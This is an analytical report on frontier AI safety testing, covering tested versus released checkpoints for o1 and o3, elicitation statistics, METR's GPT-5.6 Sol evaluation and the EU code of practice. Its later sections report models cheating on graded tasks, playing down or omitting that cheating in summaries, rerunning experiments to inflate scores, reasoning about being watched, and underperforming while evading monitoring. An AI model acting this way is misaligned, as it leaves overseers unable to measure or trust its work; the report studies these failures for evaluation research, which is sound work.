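The complaint about labeling is correct. In its December 5 card, OpenAI disclosed the difference only in one sentence before the risk results, which called the tested model "near-final," and in a general warning that figures for the product might vary slightly. Everywhere else it called the model "o1," so readers could not tell which tests the sentence covered. As a result, Mowshowitz made mistakes in both directions. He assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had also not been run on the released model, but OpenAI later said they had. The main refusal and hallucination figures are the same in both versions of the card, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. He also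 thought METR's much more impressive results came from the final o1, although OpenAI had said that METR tested an earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI tested how the released o1 handled harmful requests, but for dangerous abilities it published results only from the near-final checkpoint. The "final sweep before model launch" mentioned in both versions of the card most likely used that checkpoint too, because the December 19 section assigns the risk tests to it, although the phrase suggests a test of the launch version. OpenAI may also have tested the released model privately, but publishing those results would have been an easy way to end the argument over whether it released an untested model. The US and UK government institutes each tested "a version" of o1, and OpenAI did not specify which.

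OpenAI said that the base model stayed the same, but this is only limited reassurance because further training can change what a model can do. Such training had multiplied raw GPT-4's success on METR's agent tasks, though the last few weeks of work on o1 surely had a much smaller effect.

The most serious charge, that the rating was wrong, has the least support. If better instruction following had raised the released o1's hacking scores to match o1-preview's, it would have solved 25% of the college challenges and 16% of the professional ones. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low too. (OpenAI leaves the high-school challenges out of its risk evaluations.) The released o1 may have been a good deal better than that and deserved a Medium. But only a High would have stopped the release, and nobody produced evidence that o1 came near High in hacking.

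Biology is less clear because o1 was already rated Medium. Most of OpenAI's biology tests consisted of questions rather than long tasks with tools, so a model that breaks formats less often would probably gain less on them. The same doubts about whether such tests could rule out High applied to o1-preview, and testing a newer checkpoint would not have removed them.

To err on the side of caution, the Safety Advisory Group gave o1 the same rating in each category with and without its safety training, so differences in safety training, at least, cannot have lowered the official ratings.

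Mowshowitz would not have been surprised by Medium ratings for o1 in more categories, but he would have been surprised by a High. He worried that the same combination of weak elicitation and an old checkpoint might lead a company to rate a future High model as Medium. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, whether or not o1 was dangerous.

### o3 and the "nearly identical" reply

The issue came up again in April 2025, in the Financial Times report on shortened testing. According to Outsource Accelerator, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper that it was "bad practice" to release a different model from the one tested. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI answered that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI cited its testing of "near final" models as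 evidence that it still put safety first.

The former employee's rule is too strict if it bars testers from ever using an unfinished model. Early testing gives a developer time to act on what testers find. While preparing GPT-4o, OpenAI used weaknesses in earlier checkpoints to build tests for later ones. And if a model fails almost everything on an easy test, it is unlikely to reach the threshold after a few weeks of further work.

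"Nearly identical" could mean several things. Two checkpoints may be a few days of training apart and have almost the same weights, yet differ in the one behavior that was making an agent fail. OpenAI could be right that the late changes to o1 were incremental, and Roon could also be right that the released model should be better. A developer can show that two versions have nearly identical dangerous abilities only by testing both, and the accounts of OpenAI's reply to the newspaper include no results from such tests.

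OpenAI did better in the o3 system card, which came out less than a week later. The card said that OpenAI had run automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by a final automated sweep "on the launch candidates." The o1 card had not said that launch candidates were tested. For the tests that OpenAI could automate, including its hacking challenges, the tested and released versions should have differed little or not at all.

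Outside testing was less complete. OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, but METR's published results came from earlier checkpoints. OpenAI did not explain why. The most likely reason is that the launch candidates arrived late in METR's 15 days of testing, when starting again would have meant discarding most of its work. METR therefore measured its time horizon of an hour and a half on a slightly different o3 from the one customers got.

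In Pattern Labs' hacking tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI did not say whether these results came from an early checkpoint or a launch candidate. The choice of checkpoint may not matter much for this conclusion, since o3 would have had to improve considerably to do well on the hard challenges.

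In the final sweep, o3's launch candidate refused the planning steps in the long biology questions, so its score could not show whether late training had made the underlying model better at biology. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to test a helpful-only model made from the same final checkpoint. It tested a helpful-only o3 but did not say which checkpoint that model was made from.

### When the released model looked weaker

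With o3, the best-known difference between versions was in the opposite direction. OpenAI previewed the model in December 2024, four months before release, and tested it on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in a model's training data. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

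TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch tested the released model and published its results on April 18, 2025. The public o3 scored only about 10%. An article carried by BusinessGhana gives several possible reasons why OpenAI's score was higher. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power at run time, and it had used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290.

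The change of problems can probably explain only part of the drop. If the newer set contained all 180 old problems and o3 failed every one of the 110 additions, a score of 25% on the old set, or about 45 correct answers, would still come to 15.5% of the 290. The score could have fallen further if Epoch had also replaced old problems with harder ones.

More computing power is a better explanation for the 25% score. When OpenAI announced it, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings," which means letting the model do far more work on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. So a customer using o3 at ordinary settings in April may have got about what OpenAI had measured at those settings in December.

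The model itself seems to have changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview on its own reasoning puzzles, called the public o3 "a different model" that OpenAI had tuned for chat and product use. It added that every version on sale used less computing power than the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on those puzzles than the preview. Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said the company had optimized o3 for speed, cost and real-world use, so benchmark results might differ.

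The 15-point gap on FrontierMath was a marketing problem for OpenAI, because customers may have expected a model that was better at math than the one they got. From a safety point of view, a cautious developer should test a stronger version than the one it sells. It would have been alarming if the released model had scored 15 points higher than the tested one on a test of hacking.

Whether late changes make a model stronger or weaker depends on what the developer was trying to achieve, which the developer knows better than anyone. OpenAI's last changes to o1 made it better at following instructions, while its changes to o3 made it cheaper to run. The o3 case alone therefore doesn't show that late changes usually weaken a model, or that early tests err on the safe side.

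### Variants with more computing power

The safety margin from releasing an o3 that uses less computing power would also shrink if OpenAI later sold a version that uses more. When Epoch published its results, OpenAI was already planning to launch o3-pro within weeks. A "pro" variant uses more computing power on each answer, for example by working through several attempts in parallel and combining them, so it can solve problems that the ordinary version misses even with the same weights.

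Users could already get some of this extra ability by running the ordinary model many times and picking the best answer, so a developer that tests the ordinary model with many attempts has accounted for part of the difference. But repeated attempts help only users who can recognize a good answer, and a novice following a laboratory protocol often can't.

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without a separate system card. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company may have skipped a full assessment for a sensible reason, such as expecting much the same results, but that it should say so if that was the case.

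OpenAI did explain its reasoning when it released GPT-5 two months later. It treated the results for its main reasoning model as a strong proxy for those of the pro version, which used the same model with parallel computing, and did not repeat most of the safety tests. It did test the pro version on biology, because the main model was near the High threshold there and extra computing power could raise some of the scores. This is a good rule, since retesting is most valuable when a model is close to a threshold and the change is likely to raise its scores.

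### How to show that two versions are equivalent

The most direct solution is to rerun the key tests on the launch candidate, with the same tasks, scaffold and number of attempts. For o1, OpenAI could have repeated the college and professional hacking challenges on the version released on December 5. A computer can run and score these challenges, and OpenAI had time to run other tests on that version.

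Finding no significant difference between two versions isn't enough to show that they are equivalent. Take the developer whose tested checkpoint solved 35 of 100 tasks, and suppose that the launch candidate solves 37 of the same tasks. It solves six that the checkpoint failed (b) and fails four that the checkpoint solved (c). With n tasks in all, the estimated change and its standard error are

**change = (b − c) / n = 2 points**

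**standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 3.2 points**

The upper end of a one-sided 95% margin is 2 + 1.645 × 3.2, or about 7 points, so the data are consistent with both no change and a rise of 7 points. This developer's earlier total was 48 against a threshold of 50, including an allowance of 2 points for the change of version. Raising that allowance to 7 would bring the total to 53, which is above the threshold. With four times as many tasks and the same rates of disagreement, the upper end would fall to about 4.6 points.

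If the developer can rerun the whole test, it doesn't need to estimate the change at all. It can simply use the launch candidate's own score. That gives 37, plus 8 for sampling error and 3 for the elicitation gap, or 48 in total, which is below the threshold. (This assumes that the old scaffold suits the new version equally well. If late training changed how the model calls tools, someone should read the failures again.)

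Showing that the tested checkpoint and the released model are equivalent matters most for tests that nobody can repeat in the last days before a launch, such as expert probing or METR's full set of agent tasks. Testers could rerun a sample of tests chosen to be sensitive to the changes. After training that improved tool use, the sample should include attempts that failed because of malformed calls. It should include the questions on which the helpful-only model came closest to succeeding if the biology training changed. If scores on the sample barely change, the older and more thorough results probably still hold, but a large increase gives the developer a reason to delay or to widen its safety margin.

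A developer can also test a version that is stronger than anything it plans to release, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b. If that version scores low, the result can also serve as evidence about many weaker versions, including some that don't exist yet. But the developer has to check that the version is actually stronger at the task being tested. In the o1 system card, o1-preview with its safety training found a published Ebola virus gene sequence in all ten runs, while the version without safety training failed every time. Refusals can't explain that result, because the version trained to refuse succeeded. A tester who relied only on the less restricted model would have missed an ability that customers had.

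Tests run before launch don't cover changes a developer makes afterward. OpenAI released an improved o1 on December 17, 2024, 12 days after the original. Two days later, when it added the section on checkpoints, it stated in a footnote that the card did not apply to the new version or to any future update. By the time OpenAI clarified which o1 it had tested, many readers had already switched to the new version.

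By 2026 OpenAI was publishing separate safety results for at least some updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) covers an update to two models already on sale and includes new tests of jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and whether the models obey restrictions.

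## What deeper access and later tests showed

In June 2026, METR got much of the access critics had wanted for outside testers. It could test the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, and read the model's raw reasoning. It still could not measure Sol's ability reliably because the model cheated too often.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave Sol to selected "trusted partners" on June 26, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). METR (2026) published its results the same day and listed the access it had received, which answers most of the earlier complaints.

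| Earlier complaint | What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Testers worked on an unfinished checkpoint | The final checkpoint |
| Refusals could hide ability | A "railfree" version |
| Testers saw only the model's outputs | The raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers |
| METR did not know the right tool formats | A guide to setting up Codex |
| Testers could not tell whether their results were misleading | OpenAI's updated answers to a METR questionnaire |
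| Testers had too little time | METR did not say how long it had |

METR did not define "railfree", but the word suggests a version without guard rails, much like a helpful-only model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits that reading. It says that SecureBio also tested a railfree version and mentions separately that the product's filters for dangerous biology were off during those tests, so "railfree" probably describes the model itself rather than the filters around it.

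METR ran Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate a time horizon. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

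| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far above the range in which METR trusts measurements from its tasks.

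A hypothetical example shows how one set of results can give such different answers. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person a full day. It succeeds honestly in 4, fails honestly in 6 and cheats in 10. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than a day under the first two rules and longer than a day under the third.

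In general, if s is the share of attempts that succeed honestly and c is the share in which the model cheats, then

**s ≤ success rate if the model had never cheated ≤ s + c**

The lower end assumes that the model could have solved none of the tasks it cheated on, and the upper end assumes that it could have solved all of them. Excluding the cheating attempts gives s / (1 − c), which is right only if the model would have solved those tasks at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful, because a model is probably more likely to cheat when it is stuck. For o3, c was about 1%, so the choice made little difference.

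More runs would not have narrowed this range. With 2,000 attempts in the same proportions, the sampling error in the example would nearly vanish, but the bounds would still be 20% and 70%. Extra time does help if testers use it to close loopholes and rewrite instructions. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. The testers would then have to rerun the tasks and look for loopholes they had missed.

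### What METR concluded without a reliable number

METR still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

The trend that METR relied on seems to have continued. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially and that METR's original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270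 hours would take about 18 months. If the lower figure was close to the trend, the higher one would have been a sudden jump, and METR saw no sign of one in Sol's other benchmark scores.

However, METR's conclusion was weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below High, the lower of its two thresholds for self-improvement, while METR said only that it did not believe Sol reached Critical. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores, so its judgment was not a fully independent check even of the weaker claim.

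OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR had signed a standard nondisclosure agreement and seen sensitive information, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review the text. The two organizations informally understood that the review was for confidential material, and METR said the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

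Deeper access can make an evaluation better informed but less independent. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but it relied partly on the private benchmark scores when it said that Sol was not at Critical. There is no sign that OpenAI abused its right of approval, but readers have to trust METR on that point.

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 had similar limits. Anthropic gave METR API access for 10 business days, and METR tested the model on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR said it was gathering evidence about AI research ability and was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

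### Cheating and awareness of being tested

OpenAI thinks Sol cheated partly because the company had trained it to follow instructions better and be more persistent. A persistent agent that can't solve a task honestly may keep looking until it finds a way that breaks the rules. If so, the training that makes a model more useful on long tasks also makes its scores on those tasks harder to interpret.

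Cheating rates also vary between tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than the 15% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, but METR saw a record rate. Testers therefore can't apply a correction from one setting to every other score.

Access to the model's reasoning makes cheating much easier to catch. The institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good results. In its reasoning, Sol described some of its strategies as cheating, but it often played them down or left them out of its summary for the user. A tester who saw only the summary could have counted some of those results as real successes. METR's figures for Sol look less certain than its figures for earlier models partly because METR could see more of what was going wrong.

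Models may also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that does this might behave well only because it expects to be watched, or take reckless actions because it thinks the setting is artificial. OpenAI says tests with visible metagaming deserve the same caution as tests whose questions the model saw in training.

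Sol showed more visible metagaming than GPT-5.5 on a set of OpenAI's alignment tests, but almost none when OpenAI had it continue earlier conversations with real users. This suggests realistic tests can avoid much of the problem. However, tests of dangerous abilities are hard to disguise as ordinary use, because few everyday conversations involve someone trying to build a weapon or take over a network.

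OpenAI also reports that Sol said it was in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognized fewer tests or mentioned them less often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls the combination of frequent cheating and low visible awareness of being tested "unnerving", because testers may soon be unable to tell a safe model from one that is very good at deceiving them.

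The main worry for conclusions about dangerous abilities is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. Apollo tested for this by giving Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and Sol's accuracy did not fall. In about 70% of samples from another sandbagging test, Sol's account of the test's purpose was completely wrong. These results make it unlikely that Sol was sandbagging, at least in the simple settings Apollo tried. Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is also evidence against sandbagging, because it was aimed at getting high scores.

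OpenAI has less assurance about its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being caught. The results don't show that Astra does this on its own, and OpenAI found it better behaved than Sol overall. Still, written reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance is weaker evidence for Astra than it was for Sol. Testing the launch candidate does not solve this, because that model might itself be hiding abilities. Further training is more promising, since it was the most consistent way to recover the abilities that researchers had hidden on purpose.

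METR suggested that Sol's obvious misbehavior was reassuring in one respect, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to escape detection. METR added that an ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether a model has done so, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

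### Whether later tests overturned an earlier rating

The case closest to a reversal is GPT-4o, whose testing OpenAI had compressed into about a week in May 2024. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's first results, based on incomplete data, had suggested the model was safe enough to release. According to people familiar with the work, a further analysis after launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs and lead them to do dangerous or illegal things.

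OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August, rated the model's written persuasion as Medium, only slightly above Low, and its spoken persuasion as Low. The Decoder reported that an unnamed member of the Preparedness team had said in July that OpenAI did complete all the tests.

The two accounts are compatible if the "internal standard" was the line between Low and Medium. In that case, hurried testing produced a wrong first result, which supports the critics, but correcting it would not have stopped the release because only a High rating would have. If the Journal's sources meant a stricter standard, the system card does not reflect it.

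OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers try versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but it released the model in mid-May, so some of the testing happened after launch. In the last of four phases, testers used the complete iPhone app. Work on the version for software developers was still under way when OpenAI wrote the model's system card. Testing after release can still find problems, but millions of people may already be using the model by then.

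OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so nobody can repeat the argument about persuasion with a newer OpenAI model. Fortune reported that some critics objected to the change at the time. A persuasion test might still show that a model is harmful, but OpenAI no longer has a persuasion capability threshold for the model to cross.

No later test is publicly known to have put o1 or o3 above a High threshold. The critics had reason to be suspicious of o1's scores. Zvi Mowshowitz thought they were so low on many tests that he would not take them seriously, even as a measure of the older checkpoint.

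The much higher hacking scores of o1's successor, o3, also make o1's scores look like a poor measure of its ability. But o3's results provide some support for o1's release. If o3, with its better tool use, was still too weak to complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks, then o1 was probably below High in hacking too. OpenAI therefore seems to have been right to place o1 below High, although its test could not establish that.

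The doubtful rating for o3 was in biology, where OpenAI had not published the scores that would have indicated High. In 2026 it published such scores for GPT-5.6, which allow a rough check. They were 80% on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge and 54% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. No version of o3 had reached either score. If OpenAI used the same thresholds in 2025, these two tests support its statement that o3 was close to High but not over it.

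A low score on the same check proves little. Sol scored only 43.5% on ProtocolQA, also below the threshold, but OpenAI still treats it as High in biology because of its results on other tests. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High three months after releasing o3. ChatGPT Agent was a different system with more tools, so its rating does not show that o3's was wrong, but it does suggest that o3 was close enough to High that a modest elicitation gap could have affected its rating.

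The lack of reversals is only moderately reassuring. Few people have reason to pay for threshold tests of a model that a better one has replaced, and outsiders usually cannot get a version without refusals. So an error could easily go unnoticed unless someone used the model to cause serious harm.

### Whether GPT-5.6 was below High in self-improvement

OpenAI's conclusion about Sol's ability to improve AI is easier to check because several outside groups have tested the model on research tasks. Under the 2025 framework, a High model has an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A Critical model could carry out AI research entirely by itself.

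OpenAI used a new set of five tests for this launch. Models had scored close to the maximum on one of the old tests, and another, OPQA, turned out to include problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Failures on those problems made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the fault, but the fault casts some doubt on earlier conclusions that relied on OPQA.

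| New test | Task | OpenAI's reading of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix | Sol improved on GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult cases |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Sol performed strongly |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | Sol improved substantially, but the task says little about very large training runs |
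| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model in five hours on one processor | Sol beat GPT-5.5 but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | OpenAI called the test closer to saturation than the original but more informative |

OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for its biology tests but does not say in its discussion of these five tests what score would have meant High. Readers can see that Sol still had weaknesses, but they can't tell how much better it would have had to perform for OpenAI to reach a different conclusion.

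In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

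On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and taking advantage of chance variation in the scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

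Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours on graphics processors, worth thousands of dollars and far more than most agent tests allow. Both models worked in a sandbox without internet access so they could not look up the paper. But Owen and Bye's summary does not mention fine-tuning the models for research or trying several scaffolds. The 15%, like OpenAI's own scores, is therefore a lower bound on what Sol could do with more help.

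At least one other test provides direct evidence that the scaffold mattered for Sol. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that two changes to the scaffold raised Sol's score on a set of public ARC reasoning puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut Sol's output to about a sixth. The official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its memory. The improved scaffold kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead.

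If better elicitation had multiplied Epoch's result by the same factor, Sol would have achieved about 43% of the human method's gain. This is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason to expect the same factor on a research project, but it suggests that Epoch's broad conclusion could hold despite a large elicitation gap. Models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of the original result, which suggests that they also had difficulty carrying out a good idea.

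Other tests found similar weaknesses in independent research:

- Prime Intellect had several models, including Sol, try to speed up the training of a small language model without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest.
- AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that gave up their most ambitious goals within a day, stuck to unpromising directions and ignored explicit instructions. A repeat of the experiment with Sol in Codex produced the same kinds of failure.
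- In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models had designed to be useful, according to Newsroom America.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favorable result. It measures how well a model chooses experiments for a research problem it is given. A separate coding agent carries out the experiments, so weak programming does not hold the model back. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This does not contradict Epoch's result, because Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and TasteVal does not ask for a new research idea. But it suggests that models became good at some parts of research while still poor at the whole job.

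A High rating does not require a model to do the whole job. A mid-career research engineer can be extremely useful without inventing a training method. Epoch's test is good evidence that Sol was below Critical, which METR also believed, but it can't show that Sol was below High.

OpenAI's own use of Sol is more relevant to High, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, on its own from a fairly vague prompt, which sounds a lot like the work of a research engineer. Sol also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's combined benchmark for self-improvement. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* reports a milder claim, which compares the model with most human interns.

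PostTrainBench suggests that Sol could not do such work reliably for every researcher, and one successful project does not show otherwise. OpenAI's below-High conclusion may well be correct, but it is the least well supported of the company's ratings for GPT-5.6, because the outside tests mostly address a higher threshold and OpenAI did not say how close Sol came to the lower one.

### Treating a threshold as met

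A developer can avoid some of these arguments by adopting the safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In the invented case B, the developer would add them because the total with all the allowances was over the threshold, even though the best guess was just under it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for all its earlier models but said it could no longer do so. It therefore applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes tighter security for the model's weights and stronger measures against weapons-related misuse. The decision followed from the weakness the company had already noticed in its biology tests for Sonnet 3.7.

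OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT Agent two months later. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. It still used this reasoning for GPT-5.6. Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, although two of those tests may be saturated. OpenAI said that the models should "precautionarily be treated as High" and that laboratory studies might eventually change the conclusion.

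OpenAI's scoring was also somewhat cautious. The earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the tacit knowledge test, below the 80% threshold, but 83.8% if every refusal counted as correct.

Precaution can inconvenience ordinary users. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models, and can get in the way of legitimate work. If Sol was less dangerous than OpenAI assumed, some of that inconvenience was unnecessary. Many people would still prefer it to a mistaken release, but it gives developers a reason not to classify every model they are uncertain about as High.

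A developer that treats a model as High still has to show that it is below the Critical threshold. Sol scored below the indicative threshold on all three of OpenAI's biology tests for Critical. On one, in which models predicted how well modified viral shells would assemble, it scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. These tests raise the same questions about elicitation as the tests for High did.

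To find out whether Sol's hacking ability was Critical, OpenAI let the model look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time with large amounts of computing power. Sol found promising weaknesses but never produced a complete working attack. The security company Irregular tested Sol on nine of the hardest challenges in its own set, and Sol solved none. With only nine challenges, that result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 28%, so OpenAI's longer campaigns are the stronger evidence.

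OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, within two months, on September 3, 2026. It was the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra's rating does not show that Sol's was wrong, since they are different models, but OpenAI had only a short time to distinguish one level from the next in its tests.

OpenAI did not apply the precautionary rule to Sol's self-improvement rating. It concluded that Sol was below the High threshold, not that it was unable to rule High out, even though METR had no robust measurement and OpenAI had just replaced its tests and named no score that would indicate High. OpenAI may have had better internal evidence, but the rule protects the public only if the developer is willing to admit when it is unsure.

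## Rules and access arrangements meant to settle these disputes

OpenAI alone decided whether to apply its precautionary rule to GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody outside the company could overrule it. Since 2025, regulators, researchers and some of the companies have tried to make conclusions that a model falls below a threshold depend less on the developer's own judgment. European rules address elicitation, testing time and tested versions most directly, while American state laws mostly require disclosure. Under the newest arrangements, outside evaluators work inside the companies, or a developer must wait before it uses a new model.

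### The European code on elicitation

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories get a "presumption of conformity". According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, this means regulators assume that a company that follows the code complies with the law. Other companies have to prove their compliance another way. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

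Signatories to the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize the risk that the model deceives its testers. They must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, as well as the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use. The code lists fine-tuning as an example technique, so it is somewhat closer to the promise OpenAI dropped than to OpenAI's 2025 framework. A company could still argue that fine-tuning is irrelevant to an adversary who can only send prompts.

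The code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for under-elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The first two correspond to the elicitation gap and the version change in the inequality for a below-threshold conclusion. A signatory has to justify its margin to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and a company that underestimates its elicitation gap will choose too small a margin.

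To let the AI Office check the work, the company must describe how it elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples will usually catch a common problem but miss a rare one. In the earlier invented example, where 42 of an agent's 100 attempts failed for spurious reasons, five random transcripts would include at least one of those failures about 93% of the time (1 − 0.58⁵). If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, five transcripts would include a case of cheating only about 5% of the time. The office can ask for more samples, and probably should for long agent tasks.

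The office also needs staff who can recognize a malformed tool call. The chairs of the drafting group urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change its hiring rules so that it could recruit leading experts.

The "state of the art" standard changes over time, and published reports give only partial evidence of whether a company meets it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' practices with the code. Its entry for Anthropic, for example, notes flexible token limits in hacking tests. Such entries show what a company tried, but not how much a stronger effort would have added to the results. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies also have weak frameworks to build on.

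### Twenty business days

The code says evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyze the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The standard covers both the developer's own teams and outside evaluators.

In the earlier example, where the basic work took eight days, a 20-day window would leave 12 days for elicitation, while a 15-day window would leave seven. The code also calls for enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and for engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Without these, testers could spend much of the 20 days waiting for a slow connection.

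Few outside testers have had that long. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented window among recent models. METR got access on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, and worked on the model for three of them. Four weeks is 20 business days, so the code's example is about as long as the best well-documented case. (xAI reported a longer period for Grok 4, but did not name its testers.)

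The code introduces the figure with "for example", so a company can defend a shorter window if the risk or the method calls for less time. A company can also do without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

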